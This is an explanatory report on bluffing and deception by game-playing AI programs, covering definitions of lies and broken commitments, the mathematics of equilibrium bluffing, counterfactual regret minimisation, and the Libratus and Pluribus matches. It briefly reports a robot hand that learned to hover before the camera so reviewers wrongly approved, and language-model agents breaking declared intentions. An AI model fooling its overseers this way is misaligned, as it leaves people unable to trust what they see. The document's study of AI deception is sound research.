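# Bluffing and deception by AI in Diplomacy, poker and Stratego

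## What counts as a bluff, a lie or a broken promise in these games?

In poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, a player can win by misleading the others, and computer programs now play all three at least as well as strong human players. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University created the poker programs Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019). DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) plays Stratego, a board game with concealed armies. Meta's Cicero (2022) plays Diplomacy, in which players negotiate over a map of Europe. Researchers often cite these programs in arguments about whether AI systems are honest, but not all researchers mean the same thing by "deception".

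Chess and Go programs have less deception on record, but this is little evidence that they are honest. A chess program works from the same board as its opponent, so it has no private information to misstate. It also makes no reports, only moves, which anyone can check against the board. According to the missing-incentive objection, good conduct is no evidence of honesty when a system has nothing to gain from deceiving, so a chess program's conduct can't show whether it would deceive if it had something to gain.

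Human chess players set traps, but a trap catches only an opponent who overlooks something in plain view. A program that looks for the best move against the best reply has no use for one. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that in two-player games of full information, a player can take the move with the highest value every time. That method is unsound when information is hidden, and, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann, they say it has to be replaced by "bluffing" and "little tactics of deception". A chess program's games therefore don't show whether it would deceive if it could.

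### What each game hides

In Texas hold'em, the form of poker that Libratus and Pluribus play, the dealer gives each player two cards face down and then lays up to five more face up for everyone to use. Players bet between the deals. A player facing a bet must match it, raise it or fold, and folding means giving up the hand and any chips the player has already bet. If all but one player fold, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards.

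In poker, a player hides only their face-down cards. The bets, the shared cards and the chip stacks are visible to everyone. Because an opponent's decision to fold depends on what they think the player holds, a bet can win a pot that the player's cards would have lost. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that the founding papers of game theory used poker as their example because no other popular game captures the problem of hidden information so well.

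Stratego hides more information than poker. Each side has 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other side's flag. Both players arrange their pieces in secret before the first move, and each can then see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. Perolat and colleagues put the number of possible starting arrangements at 10<sup>66</sup> for each player, against roughly a thousand possible pairs of cards in poker. When two pieces meet, the weaker one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. (The exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the 10 if it attacks first.) Both players learn the ranks of the pieces in each fight, so less stays hidden as the game goes on.

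In Diplomacy, the secrets are the players' private conversations and their orders. Seven players, each running one of the European powers of 1901, compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Armies and fleets all have the same strength. A unit can push into a defended region only if more units support the attack than the defence, and equal support usually means that nobody moves. Players make little progress alone, so they have to persuade others to help. Before each round of orders, they negotiate privately in pairs about anything they like, and then all submit their orders at the same time. Meta's Diplomacy team (2022) notes in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that no agreement is binding, so a player has to allow for both dishonesty and partners who simply change their plans.

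Every Diplomacy player can see all the units and supply centres on the board, but not the conversations between other pairs of players or the orders others have written until everyone reveals them. A poker player's cards are fixed before the first bet, whereas a Diplomacy player can promise someone an order and then change it. Much of the difficulty in judging honesty in Diplomacy comes from this freedom to revise. This applies only to full-press Diplomacy, where players negotiate freely; no-press Diplomacy has simultaneous orders but no messages.

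### The game theory, briefly

All three are games of imperfect information, which means players cannot see everything that matters. Two-player poker and Stratego are also zero-sum, which means whatever one side gains, the other loses. The other terms are easiest to see in matching pennies, a toy game that Perolat and colleagues also use to explain their method. Ann and Bob each put down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's choice. Ann wins a penny from Bob if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ.

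Suppose Ann plays heads with probability *p*. If Bob always plays tails, he wins a penny with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, so he averages 2*p* − 1 pennies a round, which is a profit when *p* is above one half. If *p* is below one half, Bob profits by always playing heads. He has nothing to exploit only when *p* is exactly one half. Ann therefore loses by being predictable, unlike a chess player with a sound move. The same reasoning applies to Bob's own choice. A plan like Ann's, which picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities, is a mixed strategy. When both play half and half, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

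In balanced two-player zero-sum games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Meta's team points out that this guarantee does not extend to games with more players, where an equilibrium still exists but playing one's part in it may not bring a good result. In Meta's Diplomacy experiments, each player's share of the score grew with the square of the supply centres held. The shares always added up to the same total, but two players could still both do better at the expense of a third. Players can therefore gain from cooperating, and they have a reason to make promises as well as to break them.

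In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. Pluribus built its initial strategy this way, starting from scratch, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, and DeepNash learned without any human games. A program trained like this has no human bluffs to copy, so if it bluffs, it does so because bluffing won games against its copies.

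### Bluffs, lies and broken commitments

A bluff is a move, within the rules, that represents a stronger position than the player holds. For example, a poker player with a seven and a two bets heavily, and everyone folds. A Stratego player moves a low-ranking piece straight at a strong one, which only a high-ranking piece could do safely. Horn, in *Practice to deceive*, finds no agreement among scholars on what bluffing is. The definition here is fairly narrow. It excludes playing a strong hand timidly to draw more money into the pot, although this misleads just as well. It also excludes the feint, which Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, define as a display of false intentions that draws attention away from the real objective.

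A lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it. Turkey tells Russia that the Turkish fleet will stay out of the Black Sea, having already decided to send it there. The definition is close to the traditional one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), and it requires a statement. A bet is not a statement, so a poker bluff is not a lie, however misleading it is. (A player who says "I have aces" while holding a seven and a two is lying as well as bluffing.)

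Deception is causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end. It doesn't require words. In the encyclopedia's example, a person packs a bag, as if for a holiday, in order to catch a thief. Deception can also work through true statements. France might truthfully assure England that no French fleet will enter the Channel this spring, without mentioning that a German fleet is about to take the North Sea. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception has to succeed, so a poker player whose bluff is called has deceived no one. The number of lies in a game can therefore be quite different from the number of deceptions.

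A commitment is broken when the speaker's final move does not carry out a stated plan, whatever the reason. Suppose Austria sincerely promises Russia that it will leave the border region of Galicia empty, then hears an hour later that Russia is about to attack, and moves in. Austria has broken a commitment without lying. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) separates two requirements for an honest commitment. The speaker must be sincere when making it and must then keep it, which gives four possible combinations.

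| | Speaker keeps the commitment | Speaker does not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere when made** | Honest commitment | Broken commitment, no lie |
| **Insincere when made** | Lie, but no broken commitment | Lie and broken commitment |

The case in the bottom left cell can easily arise. A player promises support without intending to give it, then gives it because it turns out to be the best move.

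Comparing messages with moves shows whether an agent did what it said it would do. It is harder to tell whether the agent meant what it said at the time, and studies that ignore this distinction produce numbers that are difficult to interpret. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) put agents built on language models (text-generating programs of the kind behind ChatGPT) into a simulated sustainability game and compared each intention the agents declared with what they did on the next turn. It reports a "lie rate" of 44% when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they had it. In the terms used here, both figures are rates of broken commitments. Some of the mismatches probably were lies, since mere changes of plan should not become so much more common when lying is allowed. But the 44% may well include agents that changed their plans for ordinary reasons.

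Asking a program afterwards what it meant to do does not settle whether its promise was sincere. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a user telling a language model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers seven. But repeated runs that are identical up to that last question can produce different numbers, so no particular number can have existed before the user asked. A model's later account of what it had planned for its fleet has the same weakness. Showing that a promise was insincere requires evidence of the model's plan when it made the promise. Cicero is unusual in that its designers tied its messages to explicit planned moves.

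Diplomacy players all know that promises do not bind, and some philosophers hold that this kind of shared understanding changes what counts as a lie. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody could lie to a person who had agreed to be told untruths. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing (2015)* considers a house seller who claims $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price but would accept $80,000. Standard definitions make this a lie, but the paper defends the view that it typically is not one. The philosopher Thomas Carson reaches the same conclusion about a similar case, in which two hardened negotiators expect such misstatements from each other, because neither guarantees that what they say is true.

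The argument fits Diplomacy poorly. A promise of support is useful to the player making it only if the listener relies on it, and good play depends on building that kind of trust. A player who makes a false promise is asking the listener to believe it, even though the rules permit the betrayal. Such a promise counts as a lie in this report, though whether it is wrong to make one is a separate question.

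### Deception with and without intent

Whether a program can deceive depends on whether deception requires intent. Park and colleagues deliberately avoid this question by defining deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some result other than truth, without requiring the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They argue that what matters for managing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves out intent, but for a more cautious reason, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models.

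Under the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief while knowing or believing that it is false. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intent that does not require looking inside the machine. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were some other action certain to produce that outcome, the other action would have served the agent just as well. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended the growth. She also wets the floor, but she did not intend that, because she would still water the plants if the floor were sure to get wet anyway.

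The heavy bet on a seven and a two passes this test. If a minimal bet were certain to make everyone fold, the player would have no reason to risk more, so the player intended the fold. A human player also intends the false belief behind the fold, but this is less clear for a program. The main version of the test refers to the agent's own model of the world, and DeepNash, for example, keeps no explicit estimate of what its opponent believes. It is easier to show that such a program aims to make its opponent retreat than to show that it aims to give its opponent a false belief. Ward and colleagues have a second version that suits game programs better, which infers intentions from how an agent changes its behaviour when circumstances change.

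The two definitions differ on whether a language model deceives when it repeats a popular myth, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model's training rewards it for predicting how a text will continue, rather than for truth, and this regularly produces false beliefs. On the traditional definition it is not deception, because the myth fails the intention test. The model would have the same reason to print the myth if readers were certain to believe it anyway, since their belief doesn't help it predict text. Chen, Fang and colleagues also define deception without intent, but their definition seems to exclude the myth too, because it requires that the listener's resulting action can benefit the system.

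Another of Park and colleagues' cases is harder to classify. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever human reviewers approved of what they saw. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Park and colleagues call this deception, but note that the robot had no explicit awareness of a reviewer. A system that does not represent the reviewer can hardly know that the reviewer's belief is false, so the traditional definition excludes this case. But training would not have favoured hovering if approval had been guaranteed, so someone who applied the test to the training process rather than the finished robot could arguably find something like intent there.

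A negotiating program that learned to write from human players' messages may produce a false sentence because people in that position tend to write one, or because the sentence helps it win. Park and colleagues' definition can cover both. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of that definition but, for this reason, distinguishes two kinds of deception. Deception is behavioural when misleading output is a side effect of training, and strategic when a system selects the output because misleading someone serves its objective. In this scheme, false promises about future acts can only be strategic. That standard is hard to meet because it requires evidence about how the system chose its words, not just a list of promises it failed to keep.

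Shkolnikov objects that Park and colleagues' definition, though useful for sorting risks, is too coarse to explain why a system misled anyone. His example is a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like a cover-up, but the denial is due to chance and not to its effect on the listener. A poker program with a mixed strategy also leaves the decision to bluff to chance, but unlike the coin's odds, its bluffing rate was set in training because misrepresenting a hand at that rate wins chips.

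## Why does the best strategy in poker include bluffing?

In a small enough version of poker, you can calculate exactly how often to bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a game with a single bet, which resembles the last betting round of a real hand. Ann and Bob have already put chips into a pot. Ann draws either a card that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. Only she sees it, but Bob knows how likely she was to draw a winner. She can check (bet nothing), in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet a fixed amount. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives Ann the pot, or call by matching her bet, in which case the better hand takes the pot and both bets.

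Ann should always bet when she has a winning card, because she wins the pot whether or not she bets, and Bob might add to it if she does. Her only decision is what to do with a losing card.

### How often to bluff, and how often to call

Call the pot *P* and the bet *b*, and suppose that a fraction *x* of Ann's bets are bluffs. If Bob calls a bluff, he wins the pot and Ann's bet, *P* + *b*. If he calls a winning card, he loses *b*. Folding gains him nothing and costs him nothing, since the chips in the pot no longer belong to either player. On average, calling therefore earns him *x*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *x*)*b*, which is zero when

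*x* = *b* / (*P* + 2*b*).

If Ann bluffs more often than this, Bob should call every bet, and if she bluffs less often, he should fold to every bet. At exactly this fraction, he has nothing to exploit. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the indifference principle, meaning that a player picks the mixture that makes the opponent's options equally good.

The same reasoning gives Bob's strategy. If he calls a fraction *c* of the time, a bluff wins *P* when he folds and loses *b* when he calls, so it earns Ann (1 − *c*)*P* − *cb* on average. Checking a losing card earns her nothing. The two are equal when

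*c* = *P* / (*P* + *b*).

When the bet is the size of the pot, one third of Ann's bets should be bluffs, and Bob should call half the time. When the bet is half the pot, one quarter of her bets should be bluffs, and he should call two thirds of the time. The share of bluffs rises with the size of the bet because Bob has to risk more to win the same pot, and he would stop calling if bluffs were rare.

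Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the bet is 100, and Ann draws a winning card one time in four. In eight typical hands, she has two winners and six losers. For one bet in three to be a bluff, she must bluff with one of the six losers. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same rate for this case. The table shows how many chips she takes on average over eight hands, not counting what she put into the pot earlier.

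| Ann's strategy | Bob folds to every bet | Bob calls every bet |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 200 | 400 |
| Bluffs with one losing card in six | 300 | 300 |
| Bluffs with every losing card | 800 | −200 |

The balanced strategy earns Ann 300 chips whatever Bob does. If she never bluffs, Bob can fold whenever she bets, and she earns only 200. If she always bluffs, he can call every time, and she loses 200.

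The extra 100 chips come from Ann's winning cards, which now earn 150 chips each instead of 100 because Bob sometimes calls. Her bluffs earn nothing on average, since Bob calls half the time and a bluff therefore wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100. But he calls only because some of her bets are bluffs. If he called half the time out of habit and never adjusted, she would take 300 however often she bluffed. A player who never bluffs is therefore worse off only against someone who notices and starts folding.

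Facebook AI (2019), which helped develop Pluribus, points out that the value of a bet in poker depends on what the same player does with other cards.

If Ann draws a winning card more than two thirds of the time, she can make a pot-sized bet with every card. Fewer than a third of her bets will be bluffs, so Bob should always fold. A second betting round also changes how often she should bluff. With pot-sized bets in both rounds and a winning card one time in four, she bluffs with five out of twelve losing cards in the first round, according to Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas. If Bob calls, she bets again with two fifths of those losing cards and stops bluffing with the rest.

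### From Borel to Kuhn

The mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann worked on simplified poker in the 1920s, when game theory hardly existed. In a two-player zero-sum game where both players may use mixed strategies, one player can guarantee a certain average result, and the other can prevent them from doing better. Ann's 300 chips are an example of such a result. According to Banks in *Toward a History of Game Theory*, Borel proved this for games with three and five strategies, and von Neumann published the first general proof in 1928.

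In Borel's and von Neumann's poker models, a hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. In Borel's version, from a 1938 book, a player who does not bet must fold. Von Neumann's version, published in 1944 with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, lets that player check and compare hands. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, also by Ferguson and Ferguson, shows that this difference changes which hands a player should bluff with.

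In von Neumann's game with a pot-sized bet, the first player bets with hands above 7/9 and below 1/9, and checks everything in between. Bluffs make up one ninth of all hands and strong bets two ninths, so again one bet in three is a bluff. A middling hand has a fair chance of winning if the player checks, which a bluff would give up, while the worst hands have almost no such chance to lose. This reason doesn't apply in Borel's game, where not betting means folding, so the player does better to bluff with the best of the weak hands, which gain most if the opponent wrongly calls with something even weaker.

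In von Neumann's solution, the first player never acts at random, because the deal already makes the bluffs unpredictable. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this solution fails once the player can choose among many bet sizes, and offers another in which the player bluffs at random with low hands.

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards, which made it possible to list every optimal strategy. Kuhn wrote in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that people generally thought of bluffing as psychological, and supposedly beyond mathematical treatment. In his game, Ann and Bob each put in one chip and take one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Ann either passes or bets one more chip. If she bets, Bob calls or folds. If she passes, Bob can pass or bet. If he passes too, the higher card wins. If he bets, Ann calls or folds.

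Ann has a range of equilibrium strategies, one for each probability α from 0 to 1/3. She bets with the 1, a pure bluff, with probability α, and with the 3 three times as often. With the 2 she passes, and if Bob then bets, she calls with probability α + 1/3. Bob has only one equilibrium strategy. With the 1, he bluffs a third of the time after Ann passes. With the 2, he calls a bet a third of the time, and with the 3 he always bets or calls.

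These numbers agree with the formulas for the one-bet game. The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call two thirds of the time. Ann bets with the 1 a third as often as with the 3, so a quarter of her bets are bluffs. When she bluffs, Bob is equally likely to hold the 3, with which he always calls, or the 2, with which he calls a third of the time, so he calls two thirds of her bluffs.

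When both players play optimally, Ann loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn plausibly attributes to her having to act first. She can choose α = 0 and never open with a bluff without increasing her average loss, but Bob's only optimal strategy includes bluffing.

Some poker-like games don't require bluffing, though. Kuhn also solved versions with other bet sizes, and when the bet is twice each player's initial stake, neither player needs to bluff. In that version, Ann always passes at first when she holds the 3, so if she passes and Bob holds the 1, she is as likely to hold the 3 as the 2. Even if she folded every 2, his bluff would only break even, losing two stakes as often as it won the two in the pot.

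### How a program arrives at bluffing

Nobody can solve full poker by hand. The method behind most strong poker programs is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007. A program plays both seats of the game and keeps a record of how much better each alternative action would have done. In the version that Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, apply to Kuhn's game, the program does the following:

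1. It sets up a running total for every action at every decision point, starting at zero. A decision point is everything the player can see there, meaning their own card and the bets so far. Kuhn poker has twelve.
2. It chooses actions with probabilities in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, it gives every action the same probability.
3. It deals a hand. At each decision point it works out what each action would earn on average if both seats followed their current strategies afterwards, and subtracts what the player's current mixture earns. The difference is the regret for that action.
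4. It multiplies each regret by the probability that the opponent's choices lead to this point, and adds the result to the total. It ignores how likely the player was to steer there, as if the player had meant to reach this point all along. This is the "counterfactual" part.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, and then outputs the average of all the strategies it has used.

In the first hand, all totals are zero, so both seats pass or bet with equal probability. Suppose Ann's seat gets the 2, Bob's seat gets the 1, and Ann passes. If Bob also passes, he loses his chip, a result of −1. If he bets, he wins 1 when Ann folds and loses 2 when she calls. Each happens half the time, so betting averages −0.5. His current half-and-half mixture averages −0.75, so the regret is +0.25 for betting and −0.25 for passing. Because Ann's seat passes only half the time, the program halves both numbers,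 adding +0.125 to the total for betting and −0.125 to the total for passing.

Betting now has the only positive total. The next time the program plays Bob's seat and holds the 1 after a pass, it is certain to bet, so it has begun to bluff after a single hand.

It is bluffing far too much at this stage, but the other seat's learning corrects this. In the same hand, Ann's seat would have gained by calling a bet with its 2, so its total for calling goes up and it will call more often. As calls become more common, bluffing with the 1 gains less, and regret for not passing builds up. If bluffs become too rare, calling with the 2 stops being profitable, so Ann's seat calls less and bluffing gains more again. The strategy can swing wildly from round to round. Neller and Lanctot stress that only the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, a point that readers of the method often misunderstand.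 At the equilibrium in Kuhn poker, Bob's seat bluffs with the 1 a third of the time.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this works in two-player zero-sum games. If each player's average regret is below a small number, the average strategies are within twice that number of an equilibrium, and the bound on average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The weighting in step 4 seems to matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compared CFR on Kuhn poker with fictitious play, an older method in which each player replies to the opponent's average past behaviour. After 2,000 rounds, fictitious play was still exploitable by 0.33 and showed no sign of improving. The survey links the difference between the two methods to this weighting.

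The procedure has no step about deception. The program receives the rules and the payoffs in chips, and it stores numbers for combinations of cards and bets. It can use the opponent's strategy because it plays both seats, but that strategy is only a table of how often each action follows each situation, with nothing about what the opponent believes. Brown told Popular Science, in *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that the AI "knows" an opponent would fold if it bet only with good hands. This is shorthand for how CFR works. The program stores no such rule, only totals, and the totals for bluffing rose while the other seat was folding too often.

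The same procedure scales to much larger games. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has almost 10<sup>18</sup> states, so Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together, which made the game about half a million times smaller. They ran two billion rounds in less than fourteen days on four processors. Within the smaller game, the best possible opponent could win only about 0.002 of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. Libratus and Pluribus both computed their strategies with some form of CFR. According to Brown and Sandholm, so did every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the six years before 2019.

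### Is an equilibrium bluff deception?

There is a serious argument that bluffing in poker is not deception. Suppose Bob knows Ann's strategy exactly. Before she acts, he gives her a one in four chance of holding the winning card. When she makes a pot-sized bet, he revises this to two in three, because two thirds of her bets are with winners. Over many hands, he is exactly right. He is uncertain about the card but has no false beliefs about it or about Ann. She could even give him a written copy of her strategy before the game and her average would stay at 300 chips, whereas a con artist who explained the trick in advance would make no money.

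The argument succeeds if deception means causing a false belief. An opponent who thinks "she probably has the winning card, but there's a one in three chance she's bluffing" is right about the odds, even when Ann is bluffing. On this view, an equilibrium bluff against a fully informed opponent conceals the card without deceiving anyone, much as keeping a secret does.

But when Ann is bluffing, her bet does move Bob away from the truth. Before the bet, he thought she had a losing card with probability 3/4, and afterward he puts this at only 1/3. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) defends definitions on which deception is compatible with equilibrium and does not require a lie. In its published version, a message deceives when it leaves the receiver's beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have. This definition concerns messages, but it extends easily to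 bets. If Ann had checked, Bob would have known that her card was a loser, because she always bets her winners. Her bluff is therefore deceptive by this standard, even though Bob knows how often she bluffs and reasons perfectly. Her bets with winning cards aren't deceptive, because checking would have misled him more.

Real opponents rarely know exactly how often a player bluffs. If Ann bluffs and Bob folds because he is sure she has a winning card, her bet has caused a false belief. Park and colleagues' definition does not require intent, so it covers this bluff whether a person or a program makes it. Under that definition, the same bet from the same program can deceive one opponent and not another, depending on what each knows about how the program plays. The traditional definition covers a human bluffer who hopes to convince Bob, but probably not a program trained by CFR, since a fold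 earns the program the same amount whether Bob is convinced or merely unsure.

*The Moral Poker Face* argues the opposite, that bluffing is simply a type of deception, but one that is permissible in poker, where players know it is part of the game. These players know much less than Bob does in the argument above. Everyone at a poker table knows that bluffs happen, which may be enough to excuse them, but a player can still be quite wrong about how often a particular opponent bluffs. The case for calling a bluff deception is therefore stronger in ordinary play than the equilibrium argument suggests.

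## How did Libratus and Pluribus bluff against professionals?

Two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus plays, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Counterfactual regret minimisation has to visit decision points repeatedly, and no computer could visit this many even once. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Libratus has a rough strategy for the whole game, makes a more exact calculation during each hand, and repairs gaps in its strategy overnight. Pluribus, which plays against five opponents, also has a rough strategy and calculates during play, but it makes no overnight repairs.

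### How Libratus chose its bets

Brown and Sandholm first shrank the game by allowing only certain bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot, and grouping similar hands together. In the last betting round, for example, they sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Libratus then played this smaller game against itself, using a form of regret minimisation that samples hands instead of working through all of them. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint.

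Libratus follows the blueprint in the first two of the four betting rounds. When a hand reaches the third round, Libratus builds a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solves it during play. Chess programs also analyse the current position, but in poker this is risky, because the right action depends partly on what the player would have done in situations that never came up. If Libratus assumed that its opponent had followed the blueprint so far, an opponent who had done something else could exploit it.

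Libratus guards against this by giving the imaginary opponent in its calculation a choice. With each possible hand, the opponent can either take what that hand was worth under the blueprint or play on against the new strategy. Libratus looks for the strategy that makes playing on least attractive. If the new strategy bluffed too often, for instance, the opponent would play on with middling hands, which would gain by calling. Libratus skips this safeguard the first time it solves a hand in the third round, because the simpler method often works well, and applies it every time after that.

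Brown and Sandholm tested the safeguard in three small poker games by measuring how much a perfect opponent could win. Re-solving the final round with the safeguard cut this amount by more than three quarters in every game. Re-solving without the safeguard worked even better in one game, but in another it let a perfect opponent win almost ten times as much as not re-solving.

Human players can also bet amounts that the model leaves out. If a professional bets $150 in the later rounds and the model contains only $100 and $200, Libratus adds the $150 bet and solves the hand again. Libratus also raises or lowers all its own bet sizes in a hand by a random percentage of up to 8%, so that opponents have to keep adjusting.

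Most of Libratus's strength seems to come from these calculations during play. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the full system won by 63 ± 28. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start the pot.

The overnight repairs dealt with the early betting rounds, where Libratus treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest size in its blueprint. Each night it picked three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, and computed a proper response to each. Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, and Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit weaknesses in theirs. They qualify this because Libratus computed some repairs as if the opponent would always use the new bet size, and applied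 those only against players who mostly did.

### The 2017 match

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat all four individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

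The professionals were most struck by the size of Libratus's bets. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Brown recalls that human players usually bet $25 to $100 into a $100 pot, and perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes about whether to call.

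The formulas for the one-bet game show why such bets are hard to answer. When a player bets $10,000 into a pot of $200, almost half of those bets can be bluffs, and the opponent should call only about one time in fifty. If the player makes this bet only with the best possible hand or a bluff, the second-best hand is no more useful to the caller than a mediocre one, since both beat only the bluffs. Strong players had avoided huge bets because they associated them with bad players who went all-in for no reason. Brown says that these bets work in the right situations and with the right balance of hands, and that they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

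At the end of each day, the organisers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held. Brown calls this "golden information", because poker players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. The professionals could look up which of the day's big bets had been bluffs, and they still lost. In theory, an equilibrium bluff doesn't depend on keeping the strategy secret, and this is about as close as a real match has come to testing that. The test was only partial, because a day's play was about 6,000 hands, which reveals very little of a strategy for a game this large.

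How often Libratus bluffed is not on public record. Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker program, point out that the Libratus hands were never released. They also object that the professionals had no money of their own at stake, which might have encouraged wild play by anyone who fell behind. That could have widened the margin, but it is hard to see it accounting for a loss this large by all four. (Paterson and Sanders also give the length of the match as 10,000 hands, a twelfth of the real figure.)

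### How Pluribus balances its hands

Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server. This took 12,400 core hours (hours of work by a single processor core) and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices at the time. Libratus had needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

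Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches for a better strategy from the second round onwards. When several players are still in the hand, calculating every line of play to the end would take too much computation, so it sometimes stops early and estimates what each player would win from there. In chess, a program can give the position at that point a single value. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. If a program assumes that its opponent will pick each throw a third of the time, every throw looks equally good, so the program may settle on always playing rock, which the opponent can beat by switching to paper.

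When Pluribus searches, it lets every player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. The other three each multiply the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. (The university's announcement says five strategies, but the paper and its supplement both give four.) A plan that bluffs too much does badly in this search because the other players can switch to the version that calls more, and a plan that bluffs too little does badly because they can switch to the version that folds more.

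Before choosing an action, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding. A player's two cards can be any of 1,326 combinations. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that Pluribus starts by giving each combination the same probability and updates these probabilities after every betting round. It does this as an outside observer would, seeing the bets but not the players' cards.

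Suppose such an observer thinks Pluribus is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and that its strategy is to bet with every strong hand and half of the weak ones. If Pluribus bets, the observer should think a strong hand twice as likely as a weak one. Pluribus uses these new odds in the next round to compute a strategy for all its possible hands together, and only then looks up the action for the cards it has. If its hand is weak, that action may be a bluff, and the strategy already balances the number of bluffs against the number of strong hands with which it would make the same bet.

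This is the closest Pluribus comes to tracking what its opponents believe. But the observer is an ideal one who knows Pluribus's strategy and reasons perfectly, and Pluribus never checks whether any opponent thinks this way. It also estimates the other players' likely hands indirectly, by assuming they have followed the strategy it computed for them.

Regret minimisation normally outputs the average of all the strategies it has tried. When Pluribus searches during play, it instead acts on the last one, because the average can still include a few bad actions from early rounds of the calculation. The last strategy could be easier to exploit, but Brown and Sandholm judged it too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice.

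### The 2019 matches

In the first of its two formats, Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals used fixed aliases, could study each other's habits, and knew which player was Pluribus. They shared $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on results.

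In the second format, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands this way. The copies could not team up against the human because none of them had information about who its opponents were.

| Match | Hands | Program's margin per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, each playing it separately | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
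| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 |

Libratus and Pluribus played different games, so their winning margins don't show which program is stronger. Facebook AI says that if each chip were worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, against five humans, and that professionals consider this a decisive margin.

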